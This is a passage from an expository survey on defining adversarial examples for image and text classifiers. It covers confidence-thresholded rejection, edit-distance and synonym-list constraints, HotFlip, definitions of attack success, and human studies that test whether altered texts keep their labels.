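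target = λ · (probability 1 for y) + (1 − λ) · (probability 1/K for every class),

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / r))^ρ.

Stutz and colleagues set ρ = 10, which makes the target flatten quickly. With ten classes, the target probability of the correct class is 1 for the unaltered image, 0.41 at a tenth of the limit, 0.15 at a quarter, and 0.10 from half onward, where the target is practically uniform. They hoped the classifier would stay unsure beyond the limit too, so that a confidence threshold would also catch kinds of change that never occurred in training.

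The threshold τ is set using only unaltered images from a held-out set, so that the system keeps 99% of those it classifies correctly. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, this gave a τ of about 0.6. Fixing this percentage makes classifiers with different typical confidences comparable, which a fixed τ such as 0.9 would not do.

To measure the result, they defined the confidence-thresholded robust error as A/B, where

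- A is the number of test inputs for which some permitted x′ gets a wrong label with confidence at least τ;
- B is the number of test inputs for which some permitted x′ gets any label with confidence at least τ.

At τ = 0, this is the ordinary error rate under attack. Dividing A by the total number of test inputs would estimate Wu and colleagues' q. The two rates are close for an accurate classifier, because the permitted changes include x itself and 99% of correctly classified inputs pass the threshold unaltered.

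Stutz and colleagues ran seven kinds of attack, many with repeated random starts, and kept the most confident error for each image. The table compares their method with adversarial training on equal parts of altered and unaltered images. Each classifier could reject inputs at its own 99% threshold. Both methods used only L∞ changes in training, up to 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 0.03 on the other datasets. The larger limits are 0.4 on MNIST and 0.06 on the others.

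| Dataset | Training method | Error on unaltered images, no rejection | L∞, training limit | L∞, larger limit | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | adversarial | 0.5% | 1.7% | 100% | 81.5% | 23.9% |
| MNIST | confidence-calibrated | 0.3% | 7.4% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 14.8% |
| SVHN | adversarial | 3.4% | 56.0% | 88.4% | 99.4% | 73.6% |
| SVHN | confidence-calibrated | 2.9% | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
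| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 16.6% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | confidence-calibrated | 10.1% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 23.0% |

The new method did better on nearly every kind of change absent from training, and it made fewer mistakes on unaltered images. It was weakest on CIFAR-10, where it did worse than adversarial training at the limit used in training, and both methods failed at the larger limit. Stutz and colleagues also started from random noise and searched nearby for images that received a confident label. The new method rejected all of these images on all three datasets, while the adversarially trained classifiers accepted between 72.5% and 100% of them.

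### Attackers who maximise confidence

An attacker who knows about a threshold will look for errors that pass it. The best-known evidence that this matters is in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, where Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten published detection methods with attacks tailored to each.

One method added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a classifier of ten digits and trained it on adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of the examples that an attacker made without knowing about the extra class. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the eleven-class network directly, they succeeded on every image, and the average L2 size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. For a separate detector, they combined the classifier and detector into one function with an extra class that scores highest exactly when the detector flags the input. They could then attack this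 function like any other classifier.

The method that held up best runs the classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off and flags an image if the outputs vary. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had to make changes about five times as large to evade it, but these changes were still invisible.

None of the ten methods was a plain confidence threshold. Carlini and Wagner mention the idea only in passing, saying that the reported confidence "can easily be controlled by an adversary". An attack on a threshold doesn't need a combined function, since a search for maximum confidence, like that of Biggio and colleagues, is enough. Wu and colleagues' results for an ordinary network, which rejection barely helped, support Carlini and Wagner's remark. Their results for an adversarially trained network show that confidence isn't equally easy to control in every classifier, at least with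 small changes.

Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to test a defence with strong attacks that take the defence into account, and to report how many natural inputs it wrongly flags. Stutz and colleagues did both, using attacks that maximise confidence to account for the defence. Their SVHN results suggest, however, that the search may still have been too weak. The best single run against the confidence-calibrated classifier produced an error of 23.6%, while all 84 runs together produced 39.1%. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Because combining runs raised the calibrated classifier's error so much, more attacks may well find more errors.

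Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger set of attacks in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. The table shows the share of test images for which the system either rejected the unaltered image or accepted a wrong label for a version altered within the limit.

| Dataset and L∞ limit | Adversarial training, confidence threshold | Confidence-calibrated training | Adversarial training, consistency check |
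|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.4% | 16.8% | 3.9% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 100% | 24.5% | 9.6% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 44.2% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 88.2% | 94.5% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 72.3% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 89.5% | 91.2% | 82.9% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Chen and colleagues let the system reject 5% of correctly classified images on SVHN and CIFAR-10, not 1%, and counted errors slightly differently. The ranking of the methods within each study is more informative. On SVHN, the confidence-calibrated classifier lost its lead of 17 percentage points at the smaller limit and fell behind at the larger one. On CIFAR-10, it was 22 points behind at the smaller limit. It kept a large advantage over adversarial training with a threshold only on MNIST at 0.4. Chen and colleagues attribute its weaker results to their stronger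 attacks. They did not retest the L2 and L0 changes, on which the method had done especially well.

The last column shows their own method, which searches a very small region around the input for a point with a different label and rejects the input if it finds one, whatever the model's confidence. This method did better in all six comparisons, but it still failed on more than 40% of the CIFAR-10 images at the smaller limit.

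Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, had tried to improve on confidence alone by pairing it with a second, learned score. Under Chen and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10, the method's error was 51.2% at the smaller limit, compared with 50.0% for adversarial training with a plain threshold.

### The price of rejection

Chen and colleagues object that all these error rates treat rejecting an altered input as harmless, when it often isn't. If a self-driving car's classifier rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, the car may be unable to respond and a person may have to step in. The researchers therefore also counted a rejection as an error if the change was at most 5% of the size limit for alterations. At the smaller size limits, the error of confidence-calibrated training rose from 16.8% to 92.6% on MNIST and to 100%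 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The error of adversarial training with a threshold hardly changed, rising from 50.0% to 50.1% on CIFAR-10.

The training target explains much of this. When an MNIST digit is changed by 0.02, a fifteenth of the training limit, the target probability for the correct class falls to 0.55. The method therefore comes close to training the classifier to reject slightly altered images. That is acceptable if only wrong answers matter, but an attacker who just wants to stop the system from answering will succeed easily, and a definition with τ doesn't count this as an attack.

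Tramèr proved a more general limit on what rejection can achieve. Suppose a system labels x correctly and, for every x′ within distance r of x, either gives the label y or rejects. One can then build a classifier that never rejects and labels every x′ within r/2 of x correctly:

1. If the system accepts x′, use its label.
2. If it rejects x′, search all inputs within r/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and use that label.

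The search always finds something, because x itself is within r/2 of x′ and the system accepts it. Anything it finds is at most r/2 + r/2 = r away from x, so its label must be y.

For images, the search is far too slow to carry out exactly. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does. A claim of robustness with rejection at r therefore deserves as much doubt as a claim of robustness without rejection at r/2. He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L2 changes of size 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Results backed by proofs fit the theorem much better. Their accuracy was 37% with rejection at 8/255 and 39% without rejection at 4/255.

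The construction works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including edit distance. The search can be practical for short strings. A string of 100 lower-case letters has only about 5,000 neighbours at edit distance 1. By checking them all, a program could turn a system that withstands two edits when it can reject inputs into one that withstands one edit without rejecting any.

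## From adding noise to editing text

A perturbation of an image is a vector of small numbers added to the pixels. When x is a string, the sum x + δ has no direct meaning, because an attacker can't add 0.01 to the letter "a". An edit can also make a text longer or shorter, and vectors of different lengths can't be added or subtracted. An attacker can keep halving an image perturbation, but the smallest edit to a string changes one character. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that readers can clearly see small changes to a text, and that replacing one word can drastically alter its meaning.

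Some papers on text still use the image formula. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, write x′ = x + δ with ‖δ‖ below a limit, where δ usually means adding, removing or substituting words or characters. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, define an attack as minimising ‖x′ − x‖, though they warn that image methods don't carry over directly to text. They say the attack aims for a wrong class "with a high confidence value", but their formula only requires the wrong class to score at least as high as the others.

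In such formulas, the plus sign means "apply these edits to x", and ‖δ‖ is some count of the edits. The perturbation is a list of instructions and doesn't behave like a vector, because an instruction can't be halved and the order of instructions can matter. Putting an "x" in front of "cash" and then deleting the third character gives "xcsh", but deleting the third character before adding the "x" gives "xcah".

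### Edit distance

A definition for text can drop the sum and state which strings count as permitted changes of x:

B(x) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ r }.

An adversarial example is then a string in this set that meets the other three conditions of the full definition.

For characters, a common choice of d is the edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance. It is the least number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a recursive definition:

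- If one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other.
- If the first characters match, remove both and compare what remains.
- Otherwise, the distance is 1 plus the smallest distance that remains after deleting, inserting or substituting the first character.

Suppose a spammer writes "ca.5h" for "cash". The calculation runs as follows:

1. Both strings start with "ca". Removing it leaves "sh" and ".5h".
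2. The first characters now differ, so one edit is necessary. Deleting "s" leaves "h" and ".5h", which are 2 apart. Inserting "." leaves "sh" and "5h", which are 1 apart. Substituting "." for "s" leaves "h" and "5h", also 1 apart.
3. The smallest of these is 1, so the edit distance is 1 + 1 = 2.

The altered word is permitted at r = 2 but not at r = 1. A position-by-position comparison would find three differences, because the inserted full stop shifts the last letter one place.

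Edit distance is always a whole number, so a limit of 1.5 permits the same strings as a limit of 1. It is also a metric, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes, so it obeys the triangle inequality.

The same number of edits is a larger change to a short text than to a long one. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) therefore divides the edit distance by the length of the longer string and subtracts the result from 1. Changing "call" to "ca||" gives a similarity of 0.5 if "call" is the whole text, but 0.99 if it is part of a 200-character message.

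*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) specifies in its definition which kinds of edit the attacker can make. For an attacker who can only add material, such as one altering malicious PDF files, the definition allows only insertions. The distance is then no longer symmetric, because "cash" can become "ca.sh" but "ca.sh" can't become "cash". If the definition allows only substitutions, the distance is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ, so a text with even one inserted word is outside any Hamming limit.

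### Lists of substitutes

Word-level definitions often give each word a fixed list of permitted substitutes. In "the film was good", "film" might have the substitutes "movie" and "picture", "good" might have "fine" and "nice", and the other words might have none. "Film" and "good" then have three options each, including no change, which gives nine strings, eight of them altered.

*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) surveys ways of making such lists. Some researchers use a thesaurus or a lexical database such as WordNet. Others use word embeddings, the sets of numbers a model learns for each word, and take either the k nearest words or every word within a chosen distance. Words that appear in similar contexts usually have similar embeddings, so opposites can be close together. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised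 Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) reports that "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in an ordinarily trained model. Some attacks use embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and move other related words further apart.

These lists need not produce a metric. Suppose "content" is on the list for "happy", and "satisfied" is on the list for "content" but not for "happy". Two permitted substitutions can then produce a string that isn't a permitted change of the original. The triangle inequality fails, so Tramèr's argument about rejection doesn't apply to every set of lists.

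Lists also leave out most ways of rewording a text. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, give the example of "the movie was good" and "an enjoyable thriller". A classifier can label the first phrase correctly under every listed substitution and still mislabel the second.

### A general constraint function

*Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (2018) proposes a definition that covers images and text together. In the notation used here, x′ is an adversarial example for target class t if

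the classifier gives x′ the label t, and c(x, x′) ≤ γ.

The function c returns one or more non-negative numbers, and γ contains a limit for each. For an image, c is the norm ‖x′ − x‖ and γ is the single limit r, which recovers the original definition. For a string, c can be the edit distance, or it can return several numbers, each of which must be within its limit.

The 2018 paper uses two tests for text. The first requires the average of the word embeddings to move by less than 0.2, which is meant to keep the meaning similar. But an average doesn't depend on word order, so a scrambled sentence would pass. The second test compares how probable a language model finds the two texts. The logarithms of these probabilities must differ by less than 2, so neither text can be more than about 7.4 times as probable as the other. For spam, the researchers dropped the second test because many of the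 messages were already malformed.

The search did not cover every text the definition permits. It considered only the 15 nearest neighbours of each word and stopped once it had replaced half the words. It also stopped when the target class reached a probability of τ = 0.7, a threshold that is in the algorithm but not in the definition. In one example, a spam message went from 100% "spam" to 89% "not spam". That meets the 0.7 threshold but would just miss one of 0.9. Another permitted text might have reached 0.9, but the search had already stopped.

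*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) applies the same definition to DNA. Different groups of three DNA letters can code for the same building block of a protein. The distance between two sequences is 0 if they differ only by exchanges of such groups and infinite otherwise, and γ is 0. Any list of substitutes fits the definition in the same way. The researchers reduced one network's accuracy at recognising mouse genes from 94.6% to 8.9% by changing about a tenth of the letters. The altered sequences still coded for the same proteins, whereas an embedding gives a much weaker guarantee that an edited sentence keeps its meaning.

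Ma, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing Robustness Against Character-Level Perturbations for Neural Network Language Models*, start from replacement and derive the other edits from it. Deleting a character means replacing it with an empty one, and inserting "b" after "a" means replacing "a" with "ab". They then describe a perturbation by three things:

- the probability of choosing each position for a change;
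- the density, which is the share of positions changed;
- the diversity, which is the set of candidates for each position.

Image noise is again a special case. Its density is 1, and the candidates for each pixel are all values within r of the original. The probabilities are useful for generating altered training texts, but they matter less for a worst-case definition, under which any possible adversarial string counts, however rarely random sampling would produce it.

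### A character edit as a vector

Addition does work for strings if each character is written as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per letter of the alphabet, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 elsewhere. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, use this to write a character substitution, or "flip", as a vector. With an alphabet of four letters, changing "cab" to "cad" affects only the third position:

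| Third position | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original letter, "b" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| New letter, "d" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sum x + δ now has a literal meaning, but only certain vectors δ are allowed. For example, half of the flip between "b" and "d" would give 0.5 for each, which is not a letter. Every flip has the same Euclidean length, √2.

The vector form lets an attacker use gradients to estimate how much a flip would change the classifier's loss. The estimate is the gradient entry for the new letter minus the entry for the old one. If the entries are 0.9 for "d" and 0.2 for "b", flipping "b" to "d" would increase the loss by an estimated 0.7. One gradient computation gives an estimate for every possible flip in the text. The estimates are rough because a flip is much larger than the very small steps a gradient describes.

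HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as chains of flips. An insertion shifts the rest of the word to the right, so turning "act" into "fact" changes "a" to "f", "c" to "a" and "t" to "c", then fills an empty fourth place with "t". That makes four flips for an edit distance of 1. To compare operations fairly, Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the estimate for a chain of N flips by √(2N). They describe r flips as an L0 distance of r, counting characters, but this equals the number of edits only when every edit is a substitution.

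### Vectors that match no string

Other researchers add noise to the embeddings. Miyato and colleagues did this during training because small changes are possible in embeddings but not in one-hot vectors. They aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary text. They did not present the method as a defence against attackers, since the altered embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably can't reach that layer of the model.

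A vocabulary has a finite number of words, but even a very small ball around an embedding contains infinitely many points, almost none of which is the embedding of a word. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska therefore distinguish between robustness at every point in the ball and robustness only at the points that are real words. Robustness at every point implies robustness at the words, but not the other way round. For example, a point between words may receive a wrong label with a probability of 0.95 when no real word in the ball receives one with a probability above 0.6. Because that point is not a word, it is not an adversarial example under a definition for strings.

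Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. They found that smaller balls around embedded sentences were easier to prove safe but contained fewer other sentences, so the proofs covered little real text. An embedding can also place unrelated sentences close together. In one of their examples, a language model rephrased a user's question about whether a chatbot is human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If both questions fall in the same region, a proof that the whole region gets the first question's label also proves that the second question is mislabelled.

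Building the region from real text reduces the problem. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) describes the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a word's k nearest neighbours. Casadio and colleagues draw boxes around the embeddings of altered sentences and rotate them for a closer fit. These boxes were easier to prove safe than balls and contained more unseen sentences. They still include points that match no text, so an error inside a box may not correspond to any string.

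Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a news classifier in three ways and attacked each version by flipping characters. The attack succeeded on 98.2% of texts after ordinary training, 87.4% after training with noise added to the character embeddings, and 69.3% after training with actual flips. The comparison favours the last method, since the attack used the same kind of edit. Even so, training with embedding noise gave only modest protection against actual edits.

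More recent formal work on character edits still uses edit distance as the limit. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) call a classifier robust at x if the correct class has the largest logit for every string within r edits. Their definition has no confidence threshold. To compare the sequences of vectors inside a network, they use the ERP distance. Deleting or inserting a vector counts as its norm, and substituting one vector for another counts as the norm of their difference. The distance can therefore measure a shift of 0.01 in one vector and also compare sequences of different lengths. For one-hot vectors under the L∞ norm, every edit counts as 1, so the result is the ordinary edit distance. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also presents edit distance as the appropriate measure for text.

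### Counting the permitted strings

The set of permitted strings is finite, and for lists of substitutes it is easy to count. If a text has n words and each has m substitutes, the number of strings with exactly k changed words is

C(n, k) · mᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. For 20 words with 15 substitutes each:

| Words changed | Ways to choose the words | Substitutes for each choice | Strings |
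|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 300 |
| 2 | 190 | 225 | 42,750 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 3,375 | 3,847,500 |

At 1,000 strings a second, a program could check all the single changes in under a second and all the triple changes in a little over an hour. If all 20 words may change, there are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ strings, and the program could not feasibly check them all.

Counting the strings within a limit also lets us compare limits on different kinds of edits. A limit of two word substitutions and a limit of two word edits of any kind have the same r but permit different numbers of strings. Huang and colleagues used news items of about 38 words to compare two methods that prove a classifier's label can't change within a certain limit. The median limit was 2 for both methods, but the median number of strings covered was about 1.8 × 10¹² for the method that allows only substitutions and at least 4.5 ×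 10¹² for the one that also allows insertions and deletions.

### Jumps in probability

An attacker can change an image gradually from x to x′, and the probability of the wrong class passes through every value between its start and its end. If it ends at 0.95, some image along the way has exactly 0.9. With text, there may be no intermediate versions. In one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' examples, the classifier labels a news item containing "a mood of optimism" as "World" with a probability of 0.57. Changing "mood" to "mooP" produces the label "Sci/Tech" with a probability of 0.95. No string lies between the two, so a single edit both changes the label and passes the threshold τ = 0.9.

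In other cases the label changes but no permitted string reaches the threshold. Suppose a two-class classifier labels a review "positive", with a margin of 1.2 over "negative". Only three words have substitutes, and the best substitute for each shifts the margin towards "negative" by 1.5, 0.8 and 0.3. For simplicity, assume that these shifts add up:

| Words changed | Margin of "negative" over "positive" | Probability of "negative" |
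|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.80 |

One substitution is enough if the definition requires only a changed label. A confidence threshold of 0.9 requires a margin of 2.20, which even all three substitutions together don't reach. Raising r doesn't help, because the lists contain no other substitutions. With edit distance, raising r always admits more strings, but eventually some of them have a different correct label from the original text.

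Such cases are probably rarer when the permitted set is very large. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed changes to up to 10% of a text's characters. They counted an attack as successful only if the wrong label reached a confidence threshold, which they varied from 0.5 to 0.9. Even at 0.9, their best search succeeded on more than 90% of texts.

### Characters, words and tokens

The strings that an edit limit permits depend on the unit in which edits are counted, such as characters or words. Roth and colleagues alter the sentence "The movie was absolutely fantastic and I loved it!" at several levels. Changing "fantastic" to "f4ntastic" takes one character edit, while changing "movie" to "film" takes five. Each change is a single word substitution. By contrast, adding a space to turn "free" into "f ree" takes one character edit but two word edits, a substitution and an insertion.

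Many classifiers read text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. The tokeniser, the program that divides up the text, often keeps a common word as one token but splits a rare one into several. It might keep "fantastic" whole but split "f4ntastic" into "f", "4", "nt" and "astic". Changing one character then replaces one token with four, which is a distance of 4 if the definition counts token edits. Huang and colleagues therefore specify a tokeniser for counting the attacker's edits, separate from the one inside the model. In their experiments, it splits the text at spaces.

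An attack that edits tokens directly can also produce a sequence that the tokeniser would not produce from any string. For example, the tokens "fan" and "tastic" spell "fantastic", which the tokeniser would encode as a single token. A definition for strings has to apply to the text before tokenisation.

Older word-level models replace every word outside their vocabulary with the same "unknown" token. With a 26-letter alphabet, 485 strings are at edit distance 1 from "fantastic", and almost all of them would become this token. The classifier gives those strings the same probabilities, so an attacker gains little from having so many. A character-level model processes each misspelling separately and may treat it like a different word. In the model that Ebrahimi and colleagues studied, the nearest neighbour of "taln" (altered from "talk") was "tall", and that of "loral" (altered from "local")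 was "moral".

The number of neighbours also depends on the size of the alphabet. The 5,000 or so neighbours of a 100-letter string at edit distance 1 become about 19,000 with the 95 printable characters of basic English text, and about 30 million with the roughly 150,000 characters of Unicode, the international standard for encoding text. Some of those 30 million look identical to the original, because Unicode includes invisible characters and letters from different alphabets that share a shape. Ma and colleagues allow for this by letting the changed text use a larger alphabet than the original.

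Many systems also clean up a text before classifying it. If g is the clean-up step, the classifier receives g(x′), so a string that fools the classifier directly may not fool the whole system. Unicode normalisation, for example, converts different encodings of the same character into one. An "é" can be encoded as a single character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. These encodings are two edits apart before normalisation and identical afterwards. But the standard forms of normalisation don't remove a zero-width space or turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a".

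Spelling correction removes many character edits, and Goyal and colleagues say that a spell-checker easily detects such attacks. It should work especially well against HotFlip, which tries to preserve meaning by changing a character only if the new word is not in the vocabulary. But a corrector can choose the wrong word, such as "tall" for "taln", and a simple one would leave "fare" in place of "fair" because "fare" is correctly spelled.

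## Checking that the correct label has not changed

Suppose a classifier labels the film review "The acting was great" as "positive". An attacker replaces one word, changing "great" to "terrible", and the classifier switches to "negative" with a probability of 0.99, which is above the threshold τ = 0.9. The new review is negative, so the classifier is right. The pair meets every condition of the full definition except the fourth, that the correct label of x′ is still y, so it is not a valid adversarial example.

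A small limit on the change to each pixel usually keeps an image's correct label from changing, but a small limit on edit distance doesn't ensure this for text. "I would not recommend this film" and "I would now recommend this film" differ by one character, so any limit that allows an edit at all allows this one.

### Three definitions of a successful change

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, compare three definitions that researchers had used, often without noticing the difference. Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives x, y for the correct label of x, and y′ for the correct label of x′. An attacker who moves x to some x′ within distance r succeeds if:

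- f(x′) ≠ f(x), under the "prediction change" definition;
- f(x′) ≠ y, under the "corrupted instance" definition, which treats x′ as a damaged copy of x and asks the classifier to recover the original's label;
- f(x′) ≠ y′, under the "error region" definition, which asks whether the classifier is wrong about x′ itself.

Wu and colleagues' separation property follows the corrupted-instance definition, since it compares the label of x′ with the correct label of x. The table applies all three definitions to changes to "The acting was great", whose correct label is "positive". The last column applies the full four-condition definition, assuming that the edit is permitted and the new label's confidence passes τ.

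| New word | Correct label of x′ | Classifier's label for x | Classifier's label for x′ | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | positive | positive | negative | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| terrible | negative | positive | negative | yes | yes | no | no |
| terrible | negative | positive | positive | no | no | yes | no |
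| superb | positive | negative | negative | no | yes | yes | no |

The definitions agree whenever the classifier labels x correctly and the edit does not change the correct label. Diochnos and colleagues accept that both assumptions are reasonable for images that look alike to people, but not in general. In the second row, the classifier makes no mistake, but two of the definitions still record a successful attack. Under those two definitions, a classifier that never makes a mistake can look very fragile, even though an attacker can find no errors under the error-region definition. In the third row, the classifier's output does not reflect a real change of meaning, and only the error-region definition counts this as a successful attack.

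They also mention a stronger definition, which requires the classifier's label for x′ to differ from both y and y′. The four conditions are stricter still, because they require the correct label to stay the same. If an edit turns a positive review into a negative one and the classifier labels it "neutral", the edit meets the stronger definition but not the four conditions.

Counting changed predictions can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Suppose the inputs are strings of random bits and the correct label is 1 exactly when the first two bits are both 1, but the classifier has learned to predict 1 exactly when the first ten bits are all 1. A random string has five zeros among its first ten bits on average, so an attacker needs about five edits to change the prediction from 0 to 1. To cause an error, the attacker only has to set the first two bits to 1, which takes one edit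 on average. The correct label is then 1, but the classifier almost always still predicts 0. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* proves results for rules of this kind and finds the same pattern in experiments with two learning algorithms.

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition, although they accept that the other definitions may serve as approximations when y′ is unknown. Adversarial examples still exist under the error-region definition. For uniformly random strings of n bits, they prove that changing about 1.17√n bits, or about 117 bits out of 10,000, is enough to raise any classifier's error from 1% to 50%. Ordinary text is far from uniformly random, so the proof does not apply to it.

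### A goal and four kinds of constraint

For a newly altered text, y′ is unknown until a person reads it. A search may produce thousands of candidates, so researchers rely on automatic constraints that are supposed to keep the label the same. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) complained that every attack used its own constraints, which made success rates impossible to compare. They proposed a common form with two parts. The first is a goal function, which includes any confidence threshold τ and tests whether the attack has fooled the model. The second is a set of yes-or-no constraints, which covers everything about the text itself and tests whether x′ is an acceptable change of x.

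They sort the constraints into four kinds and illustrate each with a violation, starting from Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | A change that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | the meaning stays the same | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
| Grammaticality | no new grammatical errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | few characters differ | several words become misspellings such as "5umm3r's" |
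| Non-suspicion | the text looks unmodified | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

Different attackers face different constraints. A plagiarist needs good grammar, but someone who distributes pirated PDF files can alter them visibly, because the readers want the content and don't mind the alterations.

None of the four is the same as an unchanged label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. In practice, it is more common for the meaning to change while the label stays the same. For example, "The music was great" and "The acting was great" differ in meaning, but both are positive.

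### Tightening the constraints

Morris and colleagues tested two well-known attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms, the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues and a faster method called TextFooler. They drew 100 successful examples for each attack and dataset, and ten people rated each example. The raters saw x and x′ side by side and scored the statement that the changes preserved the original meaning from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Morris and colleagues proposed requiring an average of at least 4. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's averaged 2.70.

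The wording of the question affected people's answers. Earlier studies had often asked how "similar" the two texts were, and people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. In one of the TextFooler examples, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

The researchers then made TextFooler's constraints stricter without changing its search method. They asked people whether the meaning was preserved between pairs of words and between pairs of passages, and looked for the similarity scores at which the average answer was yes. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum between whole passages to 0.98, and used a grammar checker to reject rewrites with new errors.

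| Dataset | Meaning rating, original constraints | Meaning rating, strict constraints | Attack success, original | Attack success, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

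The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in the attack success rate. Removing only this limit raised the rate back to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar checker made almost no difference.

The comparison also reversed an earlier ranking. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than the genetic algorithm's, but when Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints on the short film reviews, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1% with the original constraints, and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones). TextFooler's advantage had come from looser constraints, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the constraints behind it.

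The fall from over 80% to under 20% estimates robustness to synonym swaps that pass these particular filters. It probably overstates how many of the original examples were invalid, because a filter that raises the average rating to 4 will also reject many acceptable texts, and preserving the meaning is a stricter requirement than preserving the label.

### Asking people for the label

A more direct test of the fourth condition is to show people x′ and ask them to label it. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports such a test with 378 participants, nine word-level attacks and over 3,000 original and altered reviews of at most 50 words. Participants labelled each text positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it.

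Participants in a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave the intended label to 71.86% of altered texts. The researchers conclude that the other 28% are invalid, but participants also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11% of the unaltered texts. The difference of about 17 percentage points is a better estimate of how often the attacks changed the label.

| Attack | Intended label given | Suspected of computer alteration |
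|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |

With two labels, guessing would give 50%, so BAE and CLARE remove almost all sign of the original label. BAE, CLARE and BERTAttack all take replacements from a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it. That may explain the result, since "terrible" fits "The acting was ___" as well as "great" does. BAE was also among the least suspicious attacks, so a text can read naturally and still be invalid.

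Readers gave TextFooler's altered texts the original label almost as often as they did the unaltered texts, although Morris and colleagues' participants were unsure whether TextFooler preserved the meaning. If 85.9% of its successes on short film reviews were valid, its success rate there would fall from 86.6% to about 74%, still far above 10.6%. This calculation is rough because the two studies attacked different classifiers and chose texts differently, but it suggests that the success rate depends heavily on whether an attack must preserve the meaning or only the label.

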